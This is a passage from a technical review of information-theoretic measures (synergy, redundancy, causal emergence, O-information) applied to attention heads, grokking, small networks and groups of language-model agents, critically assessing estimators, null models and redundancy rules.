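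To get enough samples, they had a language model rewrite each problem up to 50 times with different numbers. They turned the text of the steps and answers into vectors and sorted each kind into ten clusters. On a benchmark with labelled repetitions, their score identified redundant steps with 61.91% accuracy, compared with 51.60% for a text-similarity measure and 48.38% for an information-gain measure. But three variables with ten clusters each have 1,000 possible combinations, and about 50 samples are too few to estimate the probability of each one reliably.

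*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) focuses on redundancy. It studies methods that are supposed to make a model forget part of its training data. The sources are a text's representations in the model before and after the procedure, and the target is whether the text belonged to the data to be forgotten. Redundant information, which both representations carry about the target, is the knowledge that survived. The researchers found such knowledge even where standard tests suggested the model had forgotten, and models with more of it were more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data.

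In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The sources are the model's internal representations of the image and of the text, and the target is the answer it chooses, right or wrong. They replaced one source with random noise of a similar scale to see what the model would answer from the other alone. They used a rule by Bertschinger and colleagues instead of MMI.

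Across 26 models, those with more synergy tended to be more accurate, but how strongly depended on the dataset.

| Dataset | Subject | Rank correlation between synergy and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMBench | General visual reasoning | 0.75 |
| POPE | Whether the model sees objects that aren't there | 0.74 |
| PMC-VQA | Medical images | 0.43 |
| Reefknot | Whether it misjudges what it sees | 0.36 (not significant) |

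Differences in total information between models do not fully explain the link between synergy and accuracy. On POPE, the total information from both sources had a correlation of only 0.16 with accuracy, which was not significant. When Xiu and colleagues removed the images, models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. They still describe their PID results as correlational.

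They also tracked synergy across the layers of several models by converting each layer's activations into a provisional answer. Synergy typically appeared and peaked in the middle-to-late layers, often weakened, and then rose sharply at the final layer. In the study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, the last layers were among the most redundant. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how an image and a question combine to determine an answer, while the second concerns how two attention heads jointly predict their next norms.

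## Causal emergence and synergy measured during training and across groups of agents

Synergy is also the basis of one definition of causal emergence, the claim that a large-scale description of a system predicts or determines its future in a way that its individual parts do not. An older definition, by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, does not use synergy. Three studies have applied these ideas, or closely related ones, to networks during training and to groups of language-model agents.

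### Two definitions

Hoel's definition uses effective information (EI), which he describes in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016). One sets a system to a chosen state, observes what it does next, and repeats this for every possible state equally often. Then

EI = I(X_t; X_t+1), with every state of X_t set equally often

Because the experimenter chooses the states at random, any information they share with the next state must come from their effect on it. Causal emergence is the effective information of a large-scale description minus that of the detailed one.

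In a system of two binary units, suppose that the state where both are 1 always leads to itself, and that each of the other three states leads to any of those three with equal probability. Setting all four states equally often gives an EI of 0.81 bits. A coarser description records only whether both units are 1. Each of its two states always leads to itself, so setting each half the time gives an EI of 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits higher.

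All of this gain comes from changing how often one sets each state. The detailed description puts both units at 1 a quarter of the time, and the coarse description does so half the time. If the coarse description also did so a quarter of the time, its information would be 0.81 bits as well. Hoel accepts this and compares it to the capacity of a communication channel, which depends on the sender choosing the best mix of signals.

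Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, start from recorded behaviour instead of interventions. Let X_t be the parts of a system and V_t a large-scale feature calculated from them, such as the centre of a flock of birds. V is emergent if it tells something about the system's future that no single part tells:

Un(V_t; X_t+1 | X_t) > 0

Here Un is unique information in the PID sense. They proved that a system has such a feature exactly when its parts have synergy about their joint future. "Causal" here means only that V helps predict the future.

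Computing unique information takes a lot of data and a choice of redundancy rule, so they also proposed a practical score:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_j I(X_t^j; V_t+1)

Ψ is the information a feature V provides about its own future, minus the sum of the information each part of the system provides about that future. If Ψ is positive, V is emergent under any redundancy measure that meets a few basic conditions.

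The two definitions can give different results. In this table, the first system's large-scale feature is whether both units are 1, and the second system's is the parity of the two units.

| Two binary units | Hoel: coarse EI − detailed EI | Ψ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both at 1 stays; the other three states mix | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 0.81 − 0.62 = 0.19 |
| Both redrawn at each step; parity stays the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

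The equal scores for the first system are a coincidence. In the parity system, the detailed description captures everything predictable, so Hoel's measure shows no gain. Ψ is one bit because neither unit alone predicts anything.

### How redundancy pushes the score below zero

The sum in Ψ counts shared information once for every part that has it. Suppose each of n units stores two bits. The first is the same in all the units and never changes. The second changes at random at each step, but the parity of the second bits across all the units stays the same. Let V record the shared bit and the parity.

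V provides 2 bits of information about its own future, and each of the n units provides only the 1 shared bit. So Ψ = 2 − n, which is −8 for ten units, even though the parity is as emergent with ten units as with two.

A negative score is therefore inconclusive, as Rosas and colleagues state. Ψ was negative in their simulated flock of ten birds that did not avoid one another. The flock's centre was highly predictable, but the individual birds together provided even more information about it. The review *Emergence* (2025) also notes that the method offers only a sufficient condition for emergence.

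Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, propose adding the excess back. Their simplest correction is

Ψ + (n − 1)R

where R is the redundancy among all n parts. In the example R is 1 bit, so the corrected score is 1 bit for any number of units, which is right.

The correction requires choosing a redundancy rule. Sas and colleagues used MMI in their case studies. Consider ten units that never interact, each keeping its own random bit, and let V list all ten bits. Ψ is 10 − 10 = 0. MMI counts 1 bit of redundancy, although each unit holds a different bit. The corrected score is 9 bits of emergence in a system with no interaction. Sas and colleagues say that the rules tend to agree qualitatively in practice, but they also advise careful interpretation.

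### Effective information in small networks

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, measured effective information between neighbouring layers during training. They wanted a measure that, unlike the information plane, does not depend on the dataset, since generalisation concerns inputs the network has never seen. To calculate it, they set the units of one layer to independent random values, recorded the response of the next layer, binned the activations of both, and computed the mutual information between the two layers.

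For a single connection, EI first rises with the weight and then falls, peaking at a weight of about 2.72 for the sigmoid, 1.31 for tanh and 1 for ReLU. Using 8, 16, 32 or 64 bins changed the height of the curve but not its general shape.

Saxe and colleagues had found the same rise and fall in their model of a single tanh neuron, where the binning produced it. Their ReLU unit showed no fall, so the fall here probably comes from bins that cover a fixed range.

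Marrow and colleagues trained two tiny networks. One classified iris flowers and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other classified the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. In the main experiments, they used sigmoid units and trained each network three times. They also ran versions with tanh and ReLU units. Each measurement used 10 million random inputs. Effective information (EI) changed most when the loss was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit.

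They also split EI into two parts:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

Sensitivity is the sum of the information each connection transmits when tested alone. Degeneracy is the information lost because several connections feed the same unit. The causal plane plots one against the other. In many runs, the hidden and output layers first gained sensitivity and later degeneracy, so EI rose and then fell. This resembles the fitting and compression phases, and growing weights could again be the cause.

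The layers of the MNIST network moved further apart in the causal plane than those of the iris network. Extra hidden layers that did not improve accuracy hardly moved. Marrow and colleagues suggest that differences between layers may help generalisation. But the two networks also had different sizes and training schedules, so the task may not explain the contrast.

Another of their measures is the total EI minus the sum of the information between every pair of units. It was higher in the MNIST network, which they interpret as more joint processing. Like Ψ, it can be negative. If two output units copy one binary input, the total is 1 bit, the pairs add up to 2 bits, and the score is −1 bit.

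The sample may be too small for the widest layer. The convergence check covered layers of up to six units with eight bins each, which have 262,144 possible states. With the same bins, the 25 inputs of the MNIST network would have about 4 × 10²² states, so 10 million random inputs would almost never include the same state twice. The plug-in estimate would then equal the entropy of the binned next layer, which can be higher than the information actually transmitted.

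Marrow and colleagues reported no comparison with chance. Comparing the trained networks with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer would have shown whether the arrangement of the weights mattered, or only their size. They also measured EI at a single scale, without comparing a coarse description of a network with a detailed one, so the study tracks the quantity used in Hoel's definition but does not test for causal emergence.

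*On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) adapted the method to decide which units to remove from a network, replacing the uniform noise with Gaussian noise and injecting it only at the network's input. Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) cites the small-network study. Neither paper replicates that study, and nobody else appears to have published a replication.

### Grokking as a transition driven by synergy

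Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, attribute the late, sudden generalisation of grokking to synergy between neurons. They used O-information, which Rosas and others had introduced in 2019. For n variables Z_1 to Z_n, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ_j [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)]

Three copies of one fair coin give +1 bit, indicating redundancy, while two independent coins and their exclusive-or give −1 bit, indicating synergy. If each of three units holds one bit from each of these systems, the result is 0, so a value near zero can mean either that synergy and redundancy are both absent or that they cancel out.

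The measure describes how activations vary together across inputs at one point in training. It does not involve the label or the network's next state, so it does not directly test either definition of causal emergence.

Clauw and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons to do addition modulo 97. They trained on 40% of the 9,409 possible input pairs and used five random starts per setting.

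1. They clustered the 250 neurons into ten groups with similar activations. These groups were the units of the analysis.
2. They estimated entropies with a Gaussian copula, which replaces each variable's values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order and then uses only the correlations. This avoids binning but, like the Gaussian estimator for attention heads, it can miss exclusive-or relations.
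3. They calculated Ω for every subset of the ten groups, and took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

With a weight decay of 0.1, they describe five phases.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature learning | Low | High |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises |

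A weight decay of 2.0 removed the third and fourth phases, and the network generalised sooner. At 10 and 50, the networks never grokked and had lower synergy. Clauw and colleagues suggest that a small early peak in synergy could predict grokking, but say this needs more models and statistical tests. They tested only four weight decay settings, and a weight decay of 10 or 50 may simply have stopped the networks from learning.

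They also trained high-synergy groups of neurons with all other neurons set to zero. At a weight decay of 2.0, these sub-networks grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. However, the neurons outside these groups did not do much worse, which weakens the case that synergy causes generalisation. They call these findings preliminary.

The study reports no comparison with shuffled activations, which its method needs. Ten groups have 968 subsets of three or more, and the most extreme of 968 noisy values will show some apparent synergy even if the variables are unrelated. A change in synergy over training is harder to explain this way, but the size of the groups and the strength of their correlations also change.

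Riedl and Rosas cite the study as partial support for a conjecture that redundancy dominates while a network memorises and gives way abruptly to synergy when it generalises. The timing fits poorly, because in the five-phase account test accuracy rises during decoupling, when synergy is falling. A better test would be Riedl and Rosas's prediction that penalising joint dependencies between units should delay or prevent generalisation but leave memorisation intact.

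Stramaglia also worked on a later study that found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers based on tensor networks, a technique from quantum physics, to recognise three kinds of clothing. They measured O-information among the three class scores, using a nearest-neighbour estimator instead of the Gaussian copula. It jumped from negative (mostly synergy) to positive (mostly redundancy) at what they call grokking. In a second task, classifying land cover from satellite images, the model overfitted and O-information stayed negative.

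This does not refute Clauw and colleagues, because three output scores are very different from groups of hidden neurons. A classifier that has learned its classes tends to give related scores, whatever its hidden layers are doing. The clothing model's training accuracy also levelled off near 70%, so it never reached the perfect memorisation that usually defines grokking.

The timing of other measures also varies. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a network's embedding of its inputs varies substantially. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, effective rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after generalisation, so its value at grokking was three to five times its final value. Truong also cites a measure of Fourier patterns that reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. A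 single measure that changes near the transition is therefore weak evidence about what drives the transition. None of this work repeats the original O-information experiment.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied Ψ itself to groups of AI agents. Ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are.

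Identical agents often get stuck. If the target is 87 and ten agents all guess 8, the total is 80. If they all then guess 9, the total is 90. To reach 87, they have to guess different numbers, for example seven guessing 9 and three guessing 8.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- Plain: the agents receive the rules and advice to search by halving the remaining range.
- Persona: each agent also gets a character with a name, job and personality.
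- Theory of mind: the agents get personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

Riedl treated the agents as the units, subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess, and sorted the results into two bins, low and high. The large-scale feature V was the group's total error, also sorted into two bins. Besides Ψ, he measured the synergy in the information that two agents' current guesses carry about their joint next guesses, and took the median over all pairs. He measured redundancy with Williams and Beer's original rule, I_min, and repeated the analysis with MMI.

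He compared the results with several null models. One shuffles guesses among the agents within each round, which removes stable individual roles. Another shuffles the order of the rounds in blocks of two. The main text describes time shifts that break the alignment between agents, but the appendix describes moving all the agents' guesses together, which keeps them aligned within each round. Beating that null shows that the order of rounds matters, which would also be true if the agents merely reacted to the same feedback. A stricter baseline simulates agents that all follow the same halving strategy without coordinating, and removes the behaviour they would produce.

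The choice of null decides which condition shows synergy between pairs:

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with significant synergy, I_min | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Groups with significant synergy, MMI | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| p-value with three bins, time trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| p-value with three bins, halving strategy removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

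The MMI figures also use a different bias correction, so the redundancy rule may not explain the whole difference from I_min. Riedl thinks the halving baseline is the test that best isolates coordination, and that the theory of mind condition failed under trend removal because the data are sparse. That is reasonable, but a result that is significant against one null (p = 0.025) and not against another (p = 0.991) is not robust.

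For Ψ, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined evidence from all 600 groups was still highly significant, which can happen if many p-values are moderately low. Riedl also subtracted the shuffled data's median score from each group's score. These corrected scores were typically above zero in every condition, with the strongest evidence in Plain (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and the weakest in theory of mind (p = 0.02).

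Some of the corrected scores cannot be true values of Ψ. A feature with two bins can carry at most 1 bit of information about its own future, so Ψ cannot exceed 1, yet the largest corrected score was 4.88. The shuffled score for that group must have been about −3.9 or lower, probably because the game was short and each of the ten agents looked informative by chance. The medians were much smaller, between 0.07 and 0.19 across the checks, and the significance test depends little on extreme values.

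Riedl's clearest result is that the current guesses of groups of three agents carried information about the next group error only in the theory of mind condition. But in that condition, the three agents' guesses carried no more information than those of the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes the stability of these groups to alignment between pairs.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted whether a group would find the number, controlling for condition and the difficulty of the target. Neither predicted success alone, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). When redundancy is one unit higher, each additional unit of synergy multiplies the odds of success by a further 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both a shared direction and complementary roles.

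Each group's synergy estimate is very noisy because ten rounds give only nine transitions from one round to the next, while the table for two agents and their joint future has 16 cells. About 23% of the groups finished before round ten, and Riedl reweighted the remaining groups to compensate. He randomised the prompts but not the synergy, so the regression cannot show that synergy caused success. A separate analysis tested whether the theory of mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy, and the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

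Riedl repeated the game with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. Pairwise synergy was significant overall for all four, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups solved the task only 5.5% to 14% of the time. The combined test of Ψ was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once. That instruction may have contributed to the measured effect, because repeated guesses make the next round easier to predict.

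These repetitions come from the original study, and Riedl and Rosas (2026) only restate its results. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or tested the interaction between synergy and redundancy on another task.

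## Which faults of the bottleneck studies can recur in synergy and emergence studies

Synergy and emergence studies do not measure I(X;T), so they need not share every weakness of the bottleneck studies. The table shows whether each fault found in that dispute can recur in four later studies. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the entries are inferences from the methods each study describes.

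| Fault | Attention heads (ΦID) | Grokking network (O-information) | Small networks (effective information) | Ten agents (Ψ and pairwise synergy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value infinite or fixed | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Result set by bins or a Gaussian assumption | Possibly; estimator not named | Possibly | Partly | Yes |
| Too few samples | Possibly; no correction reported | Possibly; no comparison with chance | Yes, in the widest layer | Yes, partly corrected |
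| Depends on activation scale | Indirectly | Mostly not | Yes | No |
| Correlation read as a cause | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Partly |
| Depends on a redundancy rule | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Quantities that cannot change

In a deterministic tanh network, a layer's exact activations identify the input, so I(X;T) is either infinite or fixed at log₂ N. The norms of two attention heads carry far less information. They are two of the many thousands of numbers that determine the next token, and they leave the next two norms uncertain. The mutual information between one pair of norms and the next should therefore be finite and able to change during training.

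This protection comes from discarding most of each head's output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future work should use measures that capture more of the vector, which could bring the old problem back. In the extreme case, suppose that each of two parts has a different state for every prompt and the model always picks the most probable next token. Either part alone then determines everything the model does next. Under MMI, all of this information would count as redundant, and training could not produce any synergy.

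The grokking study by Clauw and colleagues comes closer to this case because it measured O-information over inputs to a deterministic network. If each of the ten groups of neurons responded differently to each of the 9,409 possible inputs, each group would have an entropy of 13.2 bits, and so would any combination of groups. The exact O-information would then be 8 × 13.2, or about 106 bits, before, during and after grokking. A group of ReLU neurons can output only zeros for several inputs, so the true value may change slightly. But most of the reported changes probably come from how the activations are arranged, as did the changes in the binned information planes.

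The fault applies fully to effective information in small networks. The researchers fed continuous random values into deterministic layers, so with sigmoid or tanh units the result is finite only because of the binning. The fault doesn't apply to the ten agents, because their guesses are whole numbers from 0 to 50.

### Bins and Gaussian assumptions

If Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used a Gaussian estimator, as seems likely, their results depend entirely on correlations, which a few extreme values can dominate. Suppose two heads are unrelated, except that one's norm jumps to 20 standard deviations at one token and the other's does the same at the next. Over 99 transitions, the lagged correlation would be about 0.8, which the Gaussian formula converts to 0.74 bits of shared information. Replacing the norms with their ranks before the calculation would reduce this to almost nothing.

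A simple test of the Gaussian estimate is to take the logarithm of every norm and repeat the analysis. The logarithm is invertible, so it leaves the true mutual information unchanged, but it can change the estimate. Riedl and Rosas recommend rank-based (copula) or non-parametric estimators for activations that are not Gaussian.

Those estimators have difficulties too. In *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) applied a new version of ΦID to rings of 100 numbers that each follow a chaotic rule and influence their neighbours. The values were so far from Gaussian that the researchers binned them. In one regime, each number cycled through only four values, and the bin edges fell on those values. The researchers fixed this by adding a little noise to the recorded values, not to the system itself, and checked that it left the distributions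 essentially unchanged. The kernel estimates of tanh networks also relied on noise that existed only in the analysis, but there the amount of noise determined the answer.

The agent study also depends on bins, since Riedl sorted the guesses into two or three of them.

### Too few samples

Small samples bias estimates of mutual information in opposite directions in the two kinds of study. In the binary layers that Nothnagel and Geiger studied, I(X;T) equals the layer's entropy, which small samples underestimate. The mutual information between two noisy variables A and B is H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B). The pair has more possible states than either variable alone, so small samples underestimate H(A,B) the most, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high.

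Riedl and Rosas correctly warn that this inflates synergy. (Their appendix also calls plug-in entropies positively biased, which is backwards.)

The bias can be large. If two agents' guesses are independent coin flips, the true information between their present and future guesses is zero. But with nine transitions, as in the first ten rounds of Riedl's game, the plug-in estimate averages about 0.7 bits, of which roughly 0.3 would count as synergy under MMI. Riedl therefore needed the comparisons with shuffled data.

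Each pair of attention heads involves only two numbers per token, so saturation is not a concern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged over 60 prompts, which reduces random error. But if they estimated the information separately for each response, averaging would not remove the bias.

Successive norms are also not independent samples. If the norms of two unrelated heads each have a correlation of 0.9 between one token and the next, 99 transitions are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. The two heads would then typically show a chance correlation of about 0.3, compared with 0.1 if their norms were independent across tokens. The bias is therefore larger for heads whose norms change slowly, and ranking the heads does not remove it.

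### Scale

Multiplying a head's norms by ten does not change their correlations, so ΦID avoids the simplest form of the scale problem. A subtler form remains because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured the norm of each head's vector before the output projection, the matrix that converts the vector into a contribution to the rest of the model.

Doubling the first coordinate of that vector and halving the matching weights in the projection would leave every prediction unchanged. But the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0), which both have length 5, would become (6, 4) and (10, 0), with lengths of about 7.2 and 10. A previously constant norm would now vary, so two versions of the same model could get different synergy scores. The three equivalent linear networks of Saxe and colleagues had a similar problem.

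Taking the norm after the projection would avoid this. The problem should not affect the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, because the researchers used each expert's output vector. Nobody has tested how much the choice matters for heads.

### Two bits that never interact

The two sides of the bottleneck dispute agreed on the definition of mutual information, but synergy has no agreed definition. The choice of redundancy rule can produce synergy where one would expect none.

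In a system of two independent fair bits that each keep their value from one step to the next, the sources are the present bits and the target is their joint future.

- MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, as it does for two independent coins.
- The rule by Bertschinger and colleagues considers every joint distribution that preserves each source's relation to the target, and takes the smallest amount that one source adds to the other. Here only one distribution qualifies. Each bit adds 1 bit to the other, so there are 2 bits of unique information and no redundancy or synergy.

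The result also depends on the choice of target. If the target were only the future of the first bit, MMI would yield only unique information for the same system.

Mediano and colleagues arrange the 16 atoms of ΦID in a lattice and calculate each one by taking the redundancy at that point and subtracting all the atoms below it. This gives the full breakdown behind the 2 bits of Syn→Syn that MMI finds here:

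| Present information | Becomes redundant | Becomes unique to bit 1 | Becomes unique to bit 2 | Becomes synergistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to bit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to bit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The other 15 atoms sum to zero, so Syn→Syn must equal the full 2 bits. If a rule finds no redundancy in this system, the only atoms left are those for information that stays unique to each unit, at 1 bit per unit.

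The same calculation works for any two units that don't interact. If their present states carry a and b bits about their own futures, and b is the smaller, then Red→Red under MMI is zero and Syn→Syn is 2b. The pair's "synergy" is therefore twice the persistence of the less persistent unit.

This could matter for the synergistic core. Suppose four unrelated heads have norms with correlations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 from one token to the next. With Gaussian variables and MMI, their average synergy scores would be 0.51, 0.51, 0.32 and 0.14 bits, with no redundancy, so the heads with the steadiest norms would score highest. Real heads interact, so persistence is unlikely to explain everything. But a high synergy-minus-redundancy rank could partly mean that a head changes slowly and interacts little with the others, which is almost the opposite of integration. None of the published studies tests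 this.

### Is MMI wrong?

Most people expect independent bits to share no information. In their review of PID, Liardi and colleagues apply this intuition to two time series that each predict themselves well but hardly correlate with each other. They write that one would expect low redundancy and high unique information. Both MMI and the original rule by Williams and Beer fail this test, while the rule by Bertschinger and colleagues passes.

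There is a serious objection to the intuition about separate bits. The four possible futures, 00, 01, 10 and 11, could just as well be called A, B, C and D, and then nothing in the target would show that it consists of two separate bits. Each source rules out two of the four possibilities, and some researchers accept that independent sources can overlap in what they rule out. If redundancy should not depend on labels, the intuition is less convincing.

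A theorem in the review shows that one cannot have everything. With three or more sources, no decomposition can satisfy all of the following along with two basic requirements:

- Independent sources have no redundancy when the target is a copy of them.
- Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.
- No atom is negative.

The rule by Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies more of the listed properties than any other, but it works only for two sources, and critics say it can overestimate redundancy.

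The usual defence of MMI is that it agrees with several other rules for Gaussian variables. Liardi and colleagues state that this result holds only for two sources and a single-variable target. The head studies use two next norms as the target, so the result does not cover them.

MMI also gives the highest estimate of synergy for two sources. Riedl and Rosas describe it as an upper bound on redundancy, and with two sources more redundancy always means more synergy. Positive synergy under MMI is therefore weaker evidence than positive synergy under a measure that gives less redundancy.

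There are alternatives to MMI. For the numerical examples in their original ΦID paper, Mediano and colleagues used a rule by Ince that finds no redundancy between independent bits, and then checked that the results held under MMI. Liardi and colleagues call the usual choice of redundancy arbitrary, and their geometric version of ΦID starts from a definition of synergy. They tested it on two bits that each flip at every step, which for mutual information is equivalent to keeping their values, and found only unique information. They applied it to simulated brains and financial markets, but not to language models. Mediano is an author of both this work and the attention-head study.

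One can also avoid the choice by calculating a simpler quantity, the information that the whole system carries about its future minus the sum of what each unit carries about its own future. This difference is zero for the two persistent bits and 1 bit for the system where only parity persists. It can't replace a decomposition, because redundancy lowers it and transfer between units raises it. But if a pair has high Syn→Syn and a difference near zero, the result is worth checking again.

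### Rankings, untrained models and null models

The bias that comes with persistence can affect the synergistic core even if the core rests on rankings of heads rather than absolute numbers of bits. Ranking removes any error that affects all heads equally, but persistence and the resulting bias differ between heads.

They could also point to the early snapshots of Pythia-1B, which did not show the pattern. But the steadiness of the heads may also have changed later in training. Measuring the token-to-token correlation of each head's norm in those snapshots would help check this, and would need no new estimator.

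The most direct answer would be a null model that preserves each head's persistence but removes any interaction between heads. For example, it could pair one head's norms during a response with another head's norms during a response to a different prompt. Two unrelated heads with correlations of 0.9 would still score 2.4 bits under MMI, but the null would score the same, so the excess would be zero. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no null model.

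The null depends on how the data are shuffled. Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling time series in blocks, and Riedl used blocks of two rounds. Shuffling in blocks of two tokens preserves only half the transitions, so a correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.45. The two unrelated heads would then score 2.4 bits against a null of about 0.3 and look strongly synergistic. Longer blocks reduce the problem, as do nulls that simulate units acting alone, such as Riedl's halving baseline.

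### What the ablations add

The 2017 evidence that compression helps networks generalise was observational. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues disabled or damaged chosen attention heads, and both found that the harm from different heads followed the order the theory predicts. The score therefore identifies heads that matter to the model's performance, even if it is unclear what the score measures.

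The result could still be due to the synergistic heads being in the middle layers, since Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no comparison within layers. A better control would remove the higher-scoring half of each layer's heads in one run and the lower-scoring half in another, so that both runs lose the same number of heads at every depth.

Depth doesn't obviously explain the result either. Damaging the redundant heads, which are near the two ends of the network, did the least harm. It should have done the most if the middle layers were as dispensable as some pruning studies suggest. But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also cite work that found middle layers especially important for generalisation, and competition mathematics may well depend on generalisation.

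Controlling for depth would still not show that synergy is the reason removing these heads does damage. Removing a head removes everything it does, including whatever makes its norm steady. A useful test would rank heads only by how steady their norms are and remove them in that order. If this did as much damage as removing them in order of synergy, the synergy score would have added nothing to a much simpler measure. The reinforcement learning experiment could use the same control.

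The agent study has no equivalent of these ablations, because Riedl varied the instructions and not the synergy itself.

### The case for a common standard

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that PID should be the standard for claims of emergence in AI. They note that researchers use "synergy" to mean several things. In one paper it means that attention heads interact, in another that a team of agents beats its best member, and in a third that a person does better with an AI assistant. Without a shared criterion, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them.

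Their criterion is synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task, which does not depend on how a benchmark awards points. That dependence was a problem for earlier claims that abilities emerge suddenly as models grow. They accept simpler measures in place of a full decomposition, and use PID to describe what those measures capture.

The demand for a definition is reasonable, and the paper attaches testable predictions to it. For instance, for its conjecture about grokking to hold, the O-information of a network's hidden layers must turn from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy. If the O-information instead drifted smoothly with training accuracy, that would count against the conjecture.

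But the criterion is only as reliable as the synergy measure it uses. One of their tests, called emergence capacity, measures the synergy that two units have about their joint future and counts a positive score as evidence of emergence. Under MMI, the two independent bits score 1 bit and so pass the test. This score is correct in a literal sense, because neither bit alone predicts both futures, but hardly anyone would call it emergence.

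Riedl and Rosas's account of human–AI teams shows a different risk. In the experiment they cite, people did better with an AI even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. Riedl and Rosas reason that the AI's own information about the outcome is close to zero on these questions, so the improvement must be mostly synergy. But if the variable is whether the AI alone gets the answer right, it is constant across these questions. A constant adds no information, either alone or combined with other variables, so the synergy would be zero too. The improvement in accuracy may be real, and they mention that the original study also estimated a formal PID and found positive synergy, but their verbal argument does not establish that synergy.

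Riedl and Rosas acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure are "not given by the theory". In a language model, a part could be a neuron, a head, an expert or a layer. Riedl and Rosas want researchers to justify these choices theoretically and test whether the results hold under other choices.

Their reporting guidelines turn this into 14 points. Researchers should state exactly what they claim, explain each modelling choice and try an alternative, describe the null model, and test the method on small systems with known answers. One of these systems is the pair of independent bits, included because MMI and the rule by Bertschinger and colleagues give different results for it. The guidelines are meant to end "silent deviation", so researchers may depart from a point if they give a reason.

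The studies that Riedl and Rosas use as examples, each written or co-written by one of them, meet these guidelines only in part. The attention-head study tried both heads and experts as the parts, but it reports only one target and one time lag, does not name its estimator, and reports no null model.

Riedl's agent study did better, with three targets and several nulls. It also used two redundancy rules, but both of them, MMI and Williams and Beer's rule, fail the two-bit test in the same way. Under the guidelines, the second rule should come from a different family and be able to give a different result from the first.

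### Checks for future studies

- Run the entire method on two independent units that each persist over time. Mediano and colleagues' lattice gives 2 bits of Syn→Syn for this system under MMI.
- Repeat the analysis with a redundancy rule that gives a different answer for those units. Riedl's two rules do not.
- Compare the result with a null that preserves each unit's persistence. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' rankings need this most.
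- Change the bin width, or replace the values with their ranks. In the work of Goldfeld and colleagues, compression appeared and disappeared with the width of the bins.
- Repeat the estimate with half the data. Nothnagel and Geiger's coin flips show how an estimate can reflect the sample size instead of the system.
- Rescale the network's internal values without changing its outputs. Saxe and colleagues' linear networks show how far a measure can move when the function stays the same.
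- Match removed heads and control heads by layer. The ablations by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues leave depth as a possible explanation.
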